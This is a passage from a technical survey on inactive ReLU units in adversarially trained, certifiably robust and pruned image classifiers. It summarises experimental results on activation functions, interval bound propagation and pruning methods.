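Xie and colleagues attribute the results to gradient quality. A smoother input gradient helps the attack find more harmful perturbations to train on, which makes the network more robust but slightly less accurate on clean images. A smoother weight gradient gives better updates, which improve both robustness and clean accuracy. Extra computation solved the problem only partly, since a second attack step raised robust accuracy by 0.6 points but training for twice as long lowered it by 1.8.

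This experiment changes more than smoothness, because the substitute slope is also positive just below zero. In the four-unit network introduced at the start, h₃ is 0.05 below its threshold at x₁ = 1. Its ReLU slope there is 0, but the substitute slope is about 0.38, so an attacker could detect the unit before it switched on. The unit's own weights would also get a gradient, so some of the benefit might come from letting inactive units learn.

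A second experiment separates the two effects. Xie and colleagues designed SmoothReLU, which outputs zero for negative z and z − log(αz + 1)/α for positive z. Its slope rises continuously from zero and, at the initial setting of α = 400, reaches 0.8 at z = 0.01. Units with this function can die just as ReLU units do. Replacing ReLU with it still raised robust accuracy from 33.0 to 40.3 percent and clean accuracy from 68.8 to 69.4 percent. SiLU did best, with 42.3 percent robust and 69.7 percent clean accuracy, so most of its advantage over ReLU can be achieved without a gradient for inactive units.

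Experiments with ELU gave further evidence that smoothness improves robust accuracy. The usual form of ELU reached 41.1 percent. Doubling its output for negative z makes the slope jump from 2 to 1 at zero, and this lowered robust accuracy to 33.2 percent. With a version of ELU that stays smooth at the same setting, robust accuracy fell by only half a point.

Gradient masking probably doesn't explain these gains, since smooth slopes should make a network easier to attack. The SiLU network's accuracy also almost levelled off, falling only from 42.7 percent after 50 attack steps to 42.3 percent after 200.

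### Negative, near-zero and positive inputs

*RCR-AF* (2025) describes dead neurons as a particular problem in adversarial training and suggests that GELU and SiLU help partly because they keep some output for negative inputs.

Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Parameterizing Activation Functions for Adversarial Robustness*, tested the effect of negative outputs more directly. They used functions with an adjustable parameter α, each of which changes one part of ReLU's shape:

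- PReLU multiplies negative inputs by α, and PELU outputs α(eᶻ − 1) for them.
- PSiLU and PSoftplus are versions of SiLU and softplus in which a larger α gives a sharper bend near zero.
- PReLU⁺ changes the slope for positive inputs, and ReBLU makes the output curve upwards or downwards there.

For each function, a ResNet-18 was trained on CIFAR-10 with α fixed at each of several values, using a 10-step attack at ε = 8/255. Robust accuracy was measured with AutoAttack.

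Changing ReLU's behavior on negative inputs did not improve robust accuracy. PReLU and PELU ranged from about 44 to 48 percent and did best at α = 0, where both are identical to ReLU. Among functions that vary the shape near zero, ordinary SiLU reached about 47.5 percent and softplus about 44, but sharper versions of both exceeded 49 percent. On positive inputs, ReBLU improved slightly on ReLU when its output curved upwards.

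PReLU has a non-zero slope for negative inputs at every setting except α = 0, so its units cannot die as ReLU units can. If dead units were seriously limiting robustness in these networks, some of those settings should have helped. But the settings were 0.5 apart, so the smallest leak tested was 0.5, which is 50 times the usual leaky ReLU slope of 0.01. A slope that large also makes the function closer to linear, which could cancel any benefit from keeping units alive.

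In a second experiment, Dai and colleagues learned the activation functions' parameters during training. They also tried a larger network, WideResNet-28-10, and added six million synthetic images. PSSiLU, which they designed, has one parameter for the bend near zero and another for the negative side. The table gives robust accuracy in percent.

| Function | ResNet-18 | WideResNet | ResNet-18, extra images | WideResNet, extra images |
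|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 48.46 | 51.95 | 53.67 | 59.27 |
| PReLU | 47.27 | 48.51 | 53.66 | 58.74 |
| PELU | 47.34 | 48.41 | 53.29 | 58.90 |
| PSiLU | 49.64 | 51.92 | 55.20 | 60.37 |
| PSoftplus | 49.28 | 52.74 | 56.78 | 60.94 |
| PSSiLU | 49.27 | 51.47 | 58.21 | 61.96 |

PReLU and PELU were again no better than ReLU in any column. Training without extra images gave PReLU an α of about −0.4, which turns an input of −1 into an output of +0.4. Yet α = 0 had been more robust when α was fixed, which Dai and colleagues take as a sign that training has trouble finding the best value.

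PSSiLU's lead needs some caution because the paper's text and table disagree. The text reports a 2.28-point advantage over ReLU on the WideResNet without extra images, but the table shows PSSiLU 0.48 points behind. The larger figure matches the results in a 2021 version of the paper. In that version, Dai and colleagues found that training drove PSSiLU's negative-side parameter to zero, which makes it the same function as PSiLU. PSSiLU still scored three points higher than PSiLU on ResNet-18 with extra images, so part of its lead must come from how training proceeded rather than from a different kind of final shape.

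The 2021 version had also reached the opposite conclusion about the negative side. It found that positive outputs for negative inputs made networks more robust, but those networks had not been adversarially trained and the attacks were deliberately weak, so the later experiments are better evidence about adversarial training.

### Holding everything else fixed

Vision transformers, which usually use GELU, were among the most robust image classifiers of 2025. Their success is weak evidence for GELU, because they also differ from older models in architecture, size and training. *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) shows that other design choices can improve robustness. Its redesigned residual network reached 61.1 percent accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 without extra data, one point above the previous best.

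In *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, Yu, Su and Zhu (2026) ran a fairer test by changing only the activation function in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. They kept the data, training method and attack budget the same. The table lists their robust accuracies, in percent, alongside those from the two earlier studies. Only comparisons within a column are meaningful, because differences between columns also reflect the dataset and training method.

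| Function | Xie and colleagues, ImageNet | Dai and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | Yu and colleagues, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 33.0 | 48.5 | 51.4 |
| Leaky ReLU (0.01) | | | 51.2 |
| ELU | 41.1 | 45.4 | 43.1 |
| GELU | | | 51.7 |
| SiLU | 42.3 | 47.4 | 48.1 |

Leaky ReLU, with a small slope that Dai and colleagues did not test, did no better than ReLU. However, none of these studies counted dead units, and there may have been few to revive because ResNets have both batch normalization and residual connections. The result is good evidence that a small leak does not generally improve robustness, but weaker evidence that dead units do no harm where they are common.

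SiLU and ELU beat ReLU easily on ImageNet but lost to it on CIFAR-10. Xie and colleagues saw the same reversal in their own CIFAR-10 tests, although softplus, GELU and SmoothReLU still beat ReLU there by 0.7 to 2.3 points. SiLU's training error was 4.1 percent higher than ReLU's, and ELU's was 10.6 percent higher, so the SiLU and ELU networks had trouble fitting even the training images. Xie and colleagues suspect that the training settings did not suit these two functions.

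*Studying Various Activation Functions and Non-IID Data for Machine Learning Model Robustness* (2025) also found that ReLU was the best of eleven activation functions in an adversarially trained ResNet-18. However, it measured robustness only with FGSM, a one-step attack too weak to establish which function is most robust.

Yu and colleagues propose that the sharpness of the bend near zero matters most. They measure it by the function's largest second derivative, which is the fastest rate at which its slope changes. This is 0.5 for SiLU and 0.8 for GELU, and effectively infinite for ReLU. They varied it from 1 to 50 in three families of functions, including the adjustable SiLU

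z / (1 + e^(−az))

whose largest second derivative is a/2. Robust accuracy peaked when the second derivative was between 4 and 10. At a value of 7, the adjustable SiLU reached 54.8 percent, 3.1 points above GELU. The same range was best for WideResNet-28-10, for CIFAR-100 and for two other methods of adversarial training.

Dai and colleagues' results fit this range surprisingly well. When trained without extra images, their PSiLU and PSoftplus networks learned values of α that correspond to second derivatives between 4.7 and 9.9.

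The exact size of the benefit is less certain because Yu and colleagues trained each network only once and compared the best setting from a large search with standard functions they had not tuned. Sharpness cannot fully explain the benefit, since ELU has a larger second derivative than GELU but scored almost nine points lower. Yu and colleagues attribute the peak to a flatter loss, meaning one that changes less when the weights change, but they measured flatness in networks trained in the ordinary way.

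The best functions in this comparison give inactive units very little gradient. At z = −1, ordinary SiLU has a slope of about 0.07, while the version with a = 14, which scored 54.8 percent, has a slope of about −0.00001. The improvement came from smoothing a narrow region around zero while leaving the negative side almost as flat as ReLU's.

### Narrow networks and missing shortcuts

Gradients can also vanish in adversarial training because the weights shrink. *Adversarial Training from Mean Field Perspective* (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, 2023) analyses this in fully connected networks with random weights. Mean-field theory treats the pre-activations in a very wide layer as normally distributed, so a few averages describe the whole layer.

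Their activation functions multiply positive inputs by u and negative inputs by v, which covers both ReLU and leaky ReLU. If each layer has N units and the weights have variance s/N, the average squared gradient changes at each layer by the factor

s × (u² + v²)/2

He initialization, with s = 2, sets this factor to 1 for ReLU. Adversarial training then upsets the balance. It penalizes the largest change that a perturbation can make to the output, and smaller weights reduce that change. Kumano and colleagues prove that, early in training, a network with balanced initial weights follows

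s(t) = s(0) × (1 − cεt/N)

where t is training time, ε is the attack budget and c does not depend on the width or the time.

If s has fallen by 5 percent, the squared gradient shrinks to 36 percent of its size over 20 layers (0.95²⁰) and to 0.6 percent over 100 layers. Doubling the width would halve the drop in s. Residual connections avoid this shrinkage because they add 1 to each layer's factor.

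Dead units do not cause this kind of vanishing, and a small leak would not prevent it. A leak of v = 0.01 only raises (u² + v²)/2 from 0.5 to 0.50005. Dead units might still worsen the vanishing by effectively narrowing a layer, although the theory does not model this.

Kumano and colleagues found that on MNIST with ε = 0.3, a 20-layer network without shortcuts failed to fit the training data at width 256 but fit it at width 512. They also trained residual networks with ε = 0.1 and tested them with AutoAttack. The table gives robust accuracy in percent.

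| Width | 5 layers | 20 layers |
|---|---|---|
| 125 | 13.8 | 8.7 |
| 250 | 45.8 | 48.1 |
| 500 | 79.2 | 73.4 |
| 1,000 | 89.8 | 87.9 |

A network with five layers of width 250 reached 45.8 percent robust accuracy, while one with 20 layers of width 125 and the same number of weights reached only 8.7 percent. Shortcut connections alone were evidently not enough to make adversarial training work, since the narrowest networks did about as well as guessing. Kumano and colleagues attribute the poor results to a loss of capacity during training. By their measure, capacity starts out proportional to depth, then falls at a rate proportional to the square of the depth divided by the width.

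The proofs cover only very wide networks early in training, although the effect of width persisted in the fully trained networks. The analysis also leaves out normalization, so the vanishing is probably much milder in standard image classifiers.

### Capped ReLU

Another proposal is to cap each unit's output. *Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks* (2017) argued that small perturbations can grow from layer to layer in a ReLU network, and that capping the outputs limits this growth. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) had tried several alternatives to ReLU, including one capped at 6. All of them improved accuracy against some iterative attacks, but tanh, which is also bounded, lost 10 to 20 percent on the one-step attack used in training.

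In *Is ReLU Adversarially Robust?*, Sooksatra, Hamerly and Rivas (2023) report much larger gains with very low caps. Their function, max(0, min(z, β)), caps the output at β. They applied it to the second hidden layer of a small MNIST classifier and attacked the network with ε = 0.1. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Training | Cap β | Clean | FGSM (one step) | PGD (10 steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
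| Ordinary | none | 98.49 | 41.77 | 9.47 |
| Ordinary | 0.01 | 97.88 | 92.37 | 89.61 |
| Adversarial (PGD) | none | 98.67 | 91.85 | 86.74 |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 0.01 | 96.55 | 89.21 | 95.43 |

With ordinary training, a cap of 0.01 appears to work better against PGD than adversarial training does. The last row gives reason to doubt this, because the one-step attack did more damage than the 10-step attack with the same budget, which should not happen if the gradients are reliable.

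A third attack, by Carlini and Wagner, has no fixed limit on the size of the perturbation. It reduced the uncapped, ordinarily trained network to zero accuracy but left the networks capped at 0.01 with about 8 percent accuracy. An attacker with no limit can turn any digit into another, so the digits still classified correctly are cases where the attack failed to find a perturbation that works.

Sooksatra and colleagues also computed a sensitivity score from the input gradients for an image of the digit 5. The score fell from 26.2 without a cap to exactly zero with a cap of 0.1 or 0.01. They interpret this drop, and the zero gradients close to clean images, as robustness. But zero gradients also stopped FGSM on Nayebi and Ganguli's saturated networks, and those networks failed once attackers obtained usable gradients.

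The argument about growing perturbations has another weakness. Rescaling leaves a capped network's function unchanged, as it does a ReLU network's, if the cap shrinks by the same factor as the incoming weights and bias. A network with a cap of 0.01 can therefore compute every function that a network with a cap of 1 can, including the ones that are easy to fool.

A low cap changes training because a unit passes a gradient only when its pre-activation is between 0 and the cap, β. If pre-activations are centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1, and β is 0.01, only about 0.4 percent fall in that range. Nearly half of the units are at the cap, so they are active on an input but their incoming weights get no gradient from it. Sooksatra and colleagues acknowledge that this loss of gradient limits their method to small datasets such as MNIST. An attack that uses a smooth substitute for the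 capped function's slope would better test whether any of the robustness is real.

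## Inactive units in networks with provable robustness

A verifier is a program that tries to prove that no perturbation of a given input, up to a set size, changes a network's prediction. Units that stay off under every permitted perturbation make the proof easier, but training a network to be easy to verify can also switch off units that it could have used.

### Bounding one unit

Interval bound propagation (IBP) gives every unit a lower bound l and an upper bound u on its pre-activation, working through the network one layer at a time. If a layer's inputs lie in intervals with centres μ and radii r, its pre-activations lie in intervals with

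centres Wμ + b and radii |W|r

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. ReLU then turns l and u into max(0, l) and max(0, u). A unit is stable if its bounds show that it is always on or always off, and unstable if it might be either.

| Bounds l and u | State | Output h | Interval for h |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 and −1 | always off | 0 | 0 to 0 |
| 1 and 3 | always on | z | 1 to 3 |
| −1 and 3 | unstable | 0 or z | 0 to 3 |

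A verifier can replace a stable unit's output with zero if the unit is always off, or with its input z if it is always on, without introducing any error. *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) also removes the weights of always-off units from the problem.

A verifier can handle an unstable unit by branching or by approximation. Branching solves the problem once with the unit on and once with it off, so twenty unstable units can require over a million combinations. Approximation replaces the unit with straight-line bounds. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) uses the upper limit u(z − l)/(u − l), which is 0.75(z + 1) for the unstable unit in the table. At z = 0, this limit allows any output up to 0.75, although the true output is 0. With enough such errors, the verifier may fail to certify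 a robust network.

In the four-unit network introduced at the start, at the point (1, −0.2) with ε = 0.1, h₁ and h₂ are always on and h₄ is always off. Only h₃ is unstable, with bounds of −0.15 and 0.05, so the verifier has to check two cases instead of 16. As before, f is at most −0.2 with h₃ off but can reach 0.3 with h₃ on, so the network is not robust at this point. At ε = 0.04, h₃ is always off too, so the verifier needs only one case to prove that f stays below −0.3.

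Always-on units can loosen IBP's bounds, unlike always-off units. At (0.8, 0.2) with ε = 0.1, all four units are stable, with h₁ between 0.8 and 1.2 and h₂ between 0.4 and 0.8. Subtracting these intervals puts f = h₁ − h₂ between 0 and 0.8, so IBP cannot prove that f is positive. The true range is 0.2 to 0.6, because x₁ cancels out and leaves f = 2x₂. IBP misses this cancellation because it bounds h₁ and h₂ separately. The always-off units add nothing to the error, even though their output weights are 10.

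### Training for stability

Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018), in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, added a penalty on unstable units to adversarial training. For each unit, the penalty is

−tanh(1 + l × u)

The product l × u is positive if the bounds have the same sign and negative if they have opposite signs. In the table above, both stable units get a penalty of about −1 and the unstable one gets 0.96.

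Xiao and colleagues compared networks with and without this penalty, using a branching verifier with a limit of 120 seconds per image. All the networks also had L1 penalties on their weights, and the researchers removed very small weights and simplified units that were nearly always on or nearly always off. Each arrow points from the network without the stability penalty to the one with it. Provable accuracy is the share of test images for which the verifier finished a proof in time.

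| Dataset and ε | Unstable units | Average solving time (s) | Provable accuracy (%) | Clean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 278 → 101 | 6.4 → 0.5 | 91.6 → 94.3 | 98.9 → 98.7 |
| MNIST, 0.2 | 198 → 108 | 9.4 → 1.1 | 86.5 → 89.8 | 98.4 → 98.1 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 161 → 102 | 11.8 → 2.8 | 78.0 → 80.7 | 97.8 → 97.3 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 360 → 234 | 21.8 → 13.5 | 45.5 → 45.9 | 64.6 → 61.1 |
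| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 666 → 54 | 82.9 → 22.3 | 7.1 → 20.3 | 50.7 → 40.5 |

The higher provable accuracy comes mainly from faster proofs and does not necessarily mean that the networks are more robust. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, the verifier's results put the true robust accuracy between 91.6 and 94.5 percent without the penalty and between 94.3 and 94.4 percent with it, so the two networks may be equally robust. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, provable accuracy nearly tripled with the penalty, but accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack fell from 31.3 to 26.8 percent.

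These results do not show what share of the gain came from units being off, because the penalty treats always-on and always-off units alike and Xiao and colleagues do not report the number of each.

The best available clue comes from *Certified Training* (Müller, Eckert and colleagues, 2022), which reports the percentage of inactive units in CIFAR-10 networks at ε = 2/255, averaged over layers and test images. It compares adversarial training with IBP and SABR, two methods that train on interval bounds. IBP uses the whole perturbation set, while SABR, which the paper introduces, uses only a small box around a perturbation found by an attack.

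| Training | Off at the clean image | Always off | Always on | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 63.5 | 19.3 | 15.2 | 65.5 |
| SABR | 64.1 | 62.0 | 34.3 | 3.7 |
| IBP | 73.8 | 73.2 | 25.6 | 1.2 |

Compared with adversarial training, IBP training made another 64 percent of units stable, and about five sixths of these were always off. With SABR, about two thirds of the additional stable units were always off. These proportions may not hold for Xiao and colleagues' penalty. Interval bounds also overestimate the number of unstable units, probably most in the adversarially trained network.

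The table also shows that stability does not require more inactive units. The SABR network and the adversarially trained network had almost the same share of units off at clean images, but only the SABR network had nearly all of its inactive units provably off for the whole perturbation set.

### How certified training switches units off

Certified training minimizes an upper bound on the loss that any permitted perturbation could cause. In IBP training, this bound is computed from the output intervals, so wider intervals generally mean a higher loss.

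Lowering a ReLU unit's bias is an easy way to narrow its output interval. Suppose the unit's pre-activation lies between 0.5 and 1.5, so its output interval has a width of 1. Lowering the bias by 1 moves the pre-activation bounds to −0.5 and 0.5, and the output interval shrinks to a width of 0.5. Lowering it by 1.5 moves the bounds to −1 and 0, and the width falls to zero. Raising the bias would leave the width at 1. Training that rewards narrow intervals therefore pushes the unit toward inactivity, even if its output is useful.

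In interval bound propagation (IBP) training, a unit that is inactive on the clean image can still receive a gradient, because the loss depends on the upper bound on its pre-activation. The gradient is zero only when that bound is zero or below. If the bound is zero or below for every training image, the unit is dead across all of their perturbation sets, and only changes in earlier layers can revive it.

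In *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2021) found that IBP training left far more units always off than always on. The imbalance was worse with a shorter warm-up, the period in which ε rises gradually from zero. Shi and colleagues call the inactive units dead, but they classify units separately for each image, so their counts do not show how many units are dead on the whole training set.

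They also found that intervals become extremely wide before training starts. For a layer whose units each have n inputs, the average width grows by a factor of

(n/2) × (average absolute weight)

With He initialization, this factor is √(n/π), or about 102 for the largest layer they tested, which has 32,768 inputs.

To remedy this, they draw the initial weights with a standard deviation of √(2π)/n, which makes the growth factor exactly 1. They also put batch normalization in every layer, which centres the pre-activations near zero. During warm-up, they penalize wide intervals and any large imbalance between always-on and always-off units. The balance penalty compares how much each group contributes to the mean and variance of the layer's interval centres.

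The table shows average error over five runs on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. Each row adds one part to the row above. Certified error is the share of test images for which interval bounds fail to prove that the prediction is correct and robust.

| Version | Clean error (%) | Certified error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary IBP, no batch normalization | 57.1 | 69.4 |
| Batch normalization in every layer | 53.8 | 67.0 |
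| New initialization | 54.6 | 67.6 |
| Width penalty | 53.1 | 66.7 |
| Balance penalty | 51.7 | 65.6 |

The balance penalty lowered certified error by 1.2 points, both with and without the width penalty, in Shi and colleagues' experiments. Runs of the same version typically varied by 0.2 to 0.5 points, so the benefit is probably real. This is the most direct evidence that IBP training switches off too many units. Batch normalization helped more, but it also stabilizes the size of the pre-activations, so its effect is weaker evidence about inactivity.

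### What tight bounds cost

Interval training can also restrict a network without switching off any units. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) measures this with propagation tightness, which is the width of the smallest interval containing every output divided by the width that IBP computes. In the four-unit network at (0.8, 0.2), f varies by 0.4 but IBP gives 0.8, so the tightness is 0.5.

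IBP is exact only if the paths from an input to an output do not cancel each other out the way the two paths from x₁ did. Mao and colleagues prove that, in a linear network with two layers of weights, d inputs, d outputs and no zero weights, this condition leaves only 2d − 1 of the d² signs in the overall input–output matrix free to choose. For d = 10, that is 19 of 100. A linear network has no ReLUs, so dead units do not cause this loss of flexibility.

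They also compared training methods on a small CIFAR-10 network. One of these methods, IBP-R, combines adversarial training with a weak penalty based on interval bounds. The accuracy figures for IBP-R come from an earlier paper.

| Training | ε | Clean accuracy (%) | Tightness | Certified accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 2/255 | 81.2 | 0.001 | not reported |
| IBP-R | 2/255 | 78.2 | 0.033 | 62.0 |
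| SABR | 2/255 | 75.6 | 0.182 | 57.7 |
| IBP | 2/255 | 63.0 | 0.803 | 51.3 |
| Adversarial | 8/255 | 69.3 | 0.007 | not reported |
| IBP-R | 8/255 | 51.4 | 0.124 | 27.9 |
| SABR | 8/255 | 48.2 | 0.950 | 31.2 |
| IBP | 8/255 | 42.2 | 0.977 | 31.0 |

At the smaller perturbation budget, methods with tighter bounds had lower clean and certified accuracy, so IBP training restricted the network more than necessary. At the larger budget, methods with tight bounds certified more images but still lost clean accuracy.

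Doubling the width of a larger IBP network at ε = 2/255 raised clean accuracy only from 67.9 to 68.1 percent and certified accuracy from 55.9 to 56.2 percent. SABR reached 79.2 percent clean accuracy at the original width. The small gain from widening suggests that a shortage of live units is not the main problem with IBP networks. The extra units might have died in the same proportion as the others, but the weight restrictions are a likelier explanation. Mao and colleagues write that greater width improved certified accuracy in every setting, but in their table it fell slightly for IBP at 8/255, from 34.2 to 34.0 percent.

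Careful tuning narrows some of the differences between methods. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024) retrained the main methods under the same conditions. MTL-IBP, which adds an adversarial loss to the IBP loss, certified 64.4 percent of CIFAR-10 images at 2/255, compared with 56.0 percent for IBP. At 8/255, the two were almost equal, at 35.4 and 35.3 percent. MTL-IBP's clean accuracy at 8/255 was 54.3 percent, better than IBP's 48.5 percent but far below the 78.7 percent of an adversarially trained network.

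Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, object to comparing methods at a single setting, because each method can trade clean accuracy for certified accuracy. They searched for the best settings across the whole trade-off and found that recent progress was smaller than earlier papers reported, especially at larger budgets. SABR generally did best where clean accuracy was high, and MTL-IBP gave stronger guarantees. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes interval bound propagation (IBP) as the core of all recent leading methods.

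### Useful simplification or lost capacity?

Inactive units may simplify a proof without doing harm, or they may be capacity lost when training tightened the bounds. The balance penalty's benefit supports the second view, at least for IBP at a large budget. The evidence from the CTBENCH networks is more mixed. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, MTL-IBP and a related method, TAPS, had fewer active units on clean images than IBP but slightly higher clean and certified accuracy. At ε = 0.3, they kept more units active than IBP and again did slightly better. On CIFAR-10, none of the certified methods kept more units active at the larger budget.

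Inactivity cannot explain the whole drop in accuracy. The SABR and adversarially trained networks had nearly equal shares of active units on clean images, but SABR's clean accuracy was 11 points lower in CTBENCH's comparison at the same perturbation budget. Restrictions on the weights probably cause most of the drop, with excess inactivity adding to it when the budget is large.

A direct test would compare networks that differ only in their split between always-on and always-off units. They would have the same architecture, data, budget and training schedule, equal numbers of unstable units, and equally tight bounds. One way to vary the split is to add a term to Xiao and colleagues' penalty that favours one kind of stable unit over the other. If inactivity reduces capacity, the networks with more always-on units should be more accurate on clean images at the same certified accuracy. If inactivity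 only simplifies the proof, the split should make little difference.

The verifier would need to branch and have enough time to finish, since interval bounds alone would favour the always-off networks. The networks could only be matched approximately. De Bartolomeis, Clarysse and colleagues (2023) point out in *How robust accuracy suffers from certified training with convex relaxations* that nobody can change the number of unstable units while keeping everything else about a network fixed. The same is true of the split between on and off units. The comparison would therefore need many training runs and would need to show the full trade-off between clean and certified accuracy. It should also count the units that are dead on the whole training set, not just those that are off for each image.

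## Pruning and adversarial robustness

Pruning makes a network smaller by deleting parts of it. Unstructured pruning deletes individual weights, so each unit has fewer connections but the layer usually keeps its width. Structured pruning deletes whole units or filters, which leaves a narrower network that runs faster on ordinary hardware. For the same number of deleted weights, unstructured pruning usually reduces accuracy less, but the zeros it leaves are scattered, so the network runs little faster without special hardware or software.

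Deleting a dead unit leaves the network's outputs on the data unchanged, but deleting individual weights can switch units on or off. Magnitude pruning, a common rule, deletes the weights closest to zero. The table shows its effect on two units, each with four inputs equal to 1 and no bias.

| Weights | Pre-activation before | Weight left | Pre-activation after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, −0.2 | 0.1 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
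| −0.1, −0.1, −0.1, 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Pruning switches the first unit off and the second on. If the inputs come from earlier ReLUs, they are never negative, so the first unit is now dead for every network input because its only remaining weight is negative. A unit that loses all its incoming weights outputs ReLU(b) for every input, so it is dead unless its bias b is positive.

### Reviving units in pruned networks

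Liu, Ghosh and colleagues (2022), in *AP*, measure the average share of units that output zero on a training example. They call this the dead neuron rate, but it measures activation sparsity, not the share of units that are dead on the whole training set. They split the rate into a static part, from units that have lost all their weights, and a dynamic part, from units that still have weights but output zero on that example.

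Liu and colleagues pruned ResNet-20, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10 by repeatedly removing 20 percent of the remaining weights and retraining. The total rate rose, but the dynamic rate fell, partly because both rates are shares of the original number of units, and a unit that loses its last weight moves from the dynamic part to the static one. But the dynamic rates were similar before retraining and lower in the more heavily pruned networks afterward. Reclassification can't explain this difference, since retraining doesn't remove weights. They conclude that a heavily pruned network has more inactive units than is useful, and that retraining switches some of them back on.

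They support this with a bound on how much information a layer can carry about the input. A unit that is off with probability p contributes at most

p log(1/p) + (1 − p)C

where C depends mainly on how many different values the unit can output. If C is 20 bits, this is 10.5 bits for a unit that is off half the time and about 2.1 bits for one that is off 90 percent of the time. The bound falls as units become less active, but a layer with hundreds of units could still carry hundreds of bits, and naming one of ten classes takes only 3.3. A lower bound therefore doesn't show that the network has lost anything it needs.

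Their remedy, Activating-while-Pruning (AP), works alongside another pruning method. In each cycle, the other method removes 18 percent of the weights and AP removes 2 percent. AP finds the weights that changed least during training, a sign that their units were often off, and deletes the negative ones. Whitaker and Whitley's Synaptic Stripping revives units in the same way. AP then resets the remaining weights to earlier values and retrains the network. The table gives accuracy in percent with 5.7 percent of the weights left.

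| Network and dataset | Unpruned | Other method alone | AP once, at the end | AP in every cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 91.7 | 81.2 | 82.4 | 84.1 |
| VGG-19, CIFAR-10 | 92.2 | 76.9 | 78.4 | 79.2 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 77.0 | 71.5 | 72.6 | 73.5 |
| Vision transformer, CIFAR-10 | 98.0 | 82.1 | 83.6 | 84.8 |

With a third of the weights left, the gains were under one point and mostly within the variation between runs.

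It is unclear how much of the benefit comes from the revived units, because using AP in every cycle also adds a round of retraining each time. Without the reset, the single-use version scored 2.1 to 2.6 points lower on ResNet-20, a drop larger than its advantage over magnitude pruning. The ablation is also hard to reconcile with the main results, since it lists 88.5 percent for a setting where the main table lists 90.4. A fairer control would delete the same number of weights at random, then reset and retrain in the same way.

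### Encouraging units to die

*Maxwell's Demon at Work* (Dufort-Labbé, D'Oro and colleagues, 2024) takes the opposite approach with Demon Pruning, a method that encourages units to die during training and deletes the dead ones every 1,000 steps. The paper defines a unit as dead if it outputs zero on the whole training set, but the method checks only 512 examples, or 2,048 for ImageNet.

Demon Pruning acts on units mainly through batch normalization, which standardizes each pre-activation, multiplies it by a learned scale γ and adds a learned offset β. If β is −0.4 and γ is 1, the unit is on when the standardized value exceeds 0.4, which happens about a third of the time for a normal distribution. If γ is 0.1, the value has to exceed 4, which happens about 3 times in 100,000. The method penalizes γ but not β, so units with negative offsets tend to die. The penalty grows at first and then fades,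 which gives the surviving units time to recover.

Demon Pruning also adds a little random noise to the weights of live units. This noise can make a unit go dead by pushing it across its threshold, and a dead unit gets neither noise nor gradient to bring it back. In small experiments on MNIST, adding noise to dead units as well left far fewer units dead. Doing so made little difference in Demon Pruning, probably because the method deletes dead units before they can recover.

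The table compares Demon Pruning with the two strongest rival methods on ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet with Adam. Each pair of figures shows results at about 80 and 90 percent weight sparsity.

| Method | Accuracy (%) | Computation per image, relative to unpruned |
|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 75.0 | 1 |
| EarlySNAP | 68.7, 63.8 | 0.63, 0.45 |
| EarlyCroP-S | 68.3, 64.2 | 0.66, 0.50 |
| Demon Pruning | 71.5, 66.3 | 0.49, 0.34 |

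Demon Pruning removed 62 percent of the units in the first case and 74 percent in the second. Its advantage over other pruning methods depends on the optimizer. With gradient descent with momentum, it performed about as well as the others on ResNet-18, worse on VGG-16 at high sparsity and slightly better on ResNet-50. More units died with Adam, which Dufort-Labbé and colleagues attribute mainly to Adam's settings.

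AP and Demon Pruning are different responses to the same problem. When a network can keep only a fixed number of weights, those attached to a dead unit are wasted. AP is meant to put them to use, while Demon Pruning deletes them along with the unit.

Neither set of accuracy figures measures robustness. Demon Pruning might remove some units that an attacker could activate, like h₃ in the four-unit network, but it checks activity only on clean images, so it can't distinguish them from harmless ones.

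### Pruning without adversarial training

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness*, argue that moderate sparsity makes ordinarily trained networks more robust and that too much makes them less so. They start with a linear classifier for two equally common classes. Let w be its weights, t its accuracy on each class, and d the difference between the average correctly classified inputs of the two classes. Then

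- the average distance an l₂ attack must move an input is (t/2) × w·d/‖w‖₂, counting misclassified inputs as zero, and
- accuracy under an l∞ attack with budget ε is at most (t/2) × w·d/(ε‖w‖₁).

Suppose w = (3, 1) and d = (2, 1). Pruning the smaller weight raises w·d/‖w‖₁ from 1.75 to 2 but lowers w·d/‖w‖₂ from 2.21 to 2. Sparsity can therefore help against l∞ attacks and hurt against l₂ attacks. However, the l∞ formula gives only an upper limit on robust accuracy, so raising that limit does not guarantee higher accuracy.

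One theorem covers deep ReLU networks in which each weight is deleted at random with a fixed probability. It proves that a bound on the average local Lipschitz constant falls as this probability rises. In the proof, this reduction comes from the chance that the deletions leave the entire last hidden layer off. The network's output is then constant, so small perturbations cannot change it. At 90 percent sparsity, a unit with 300 inputs loses all its incoming weights with probability 0.9³⁰⁰, or about 2 in 10¹⁴, and a layer of 100 such units is off only if every unit is. The guaranteed reduction is therefore negligible in a network of realistic width.

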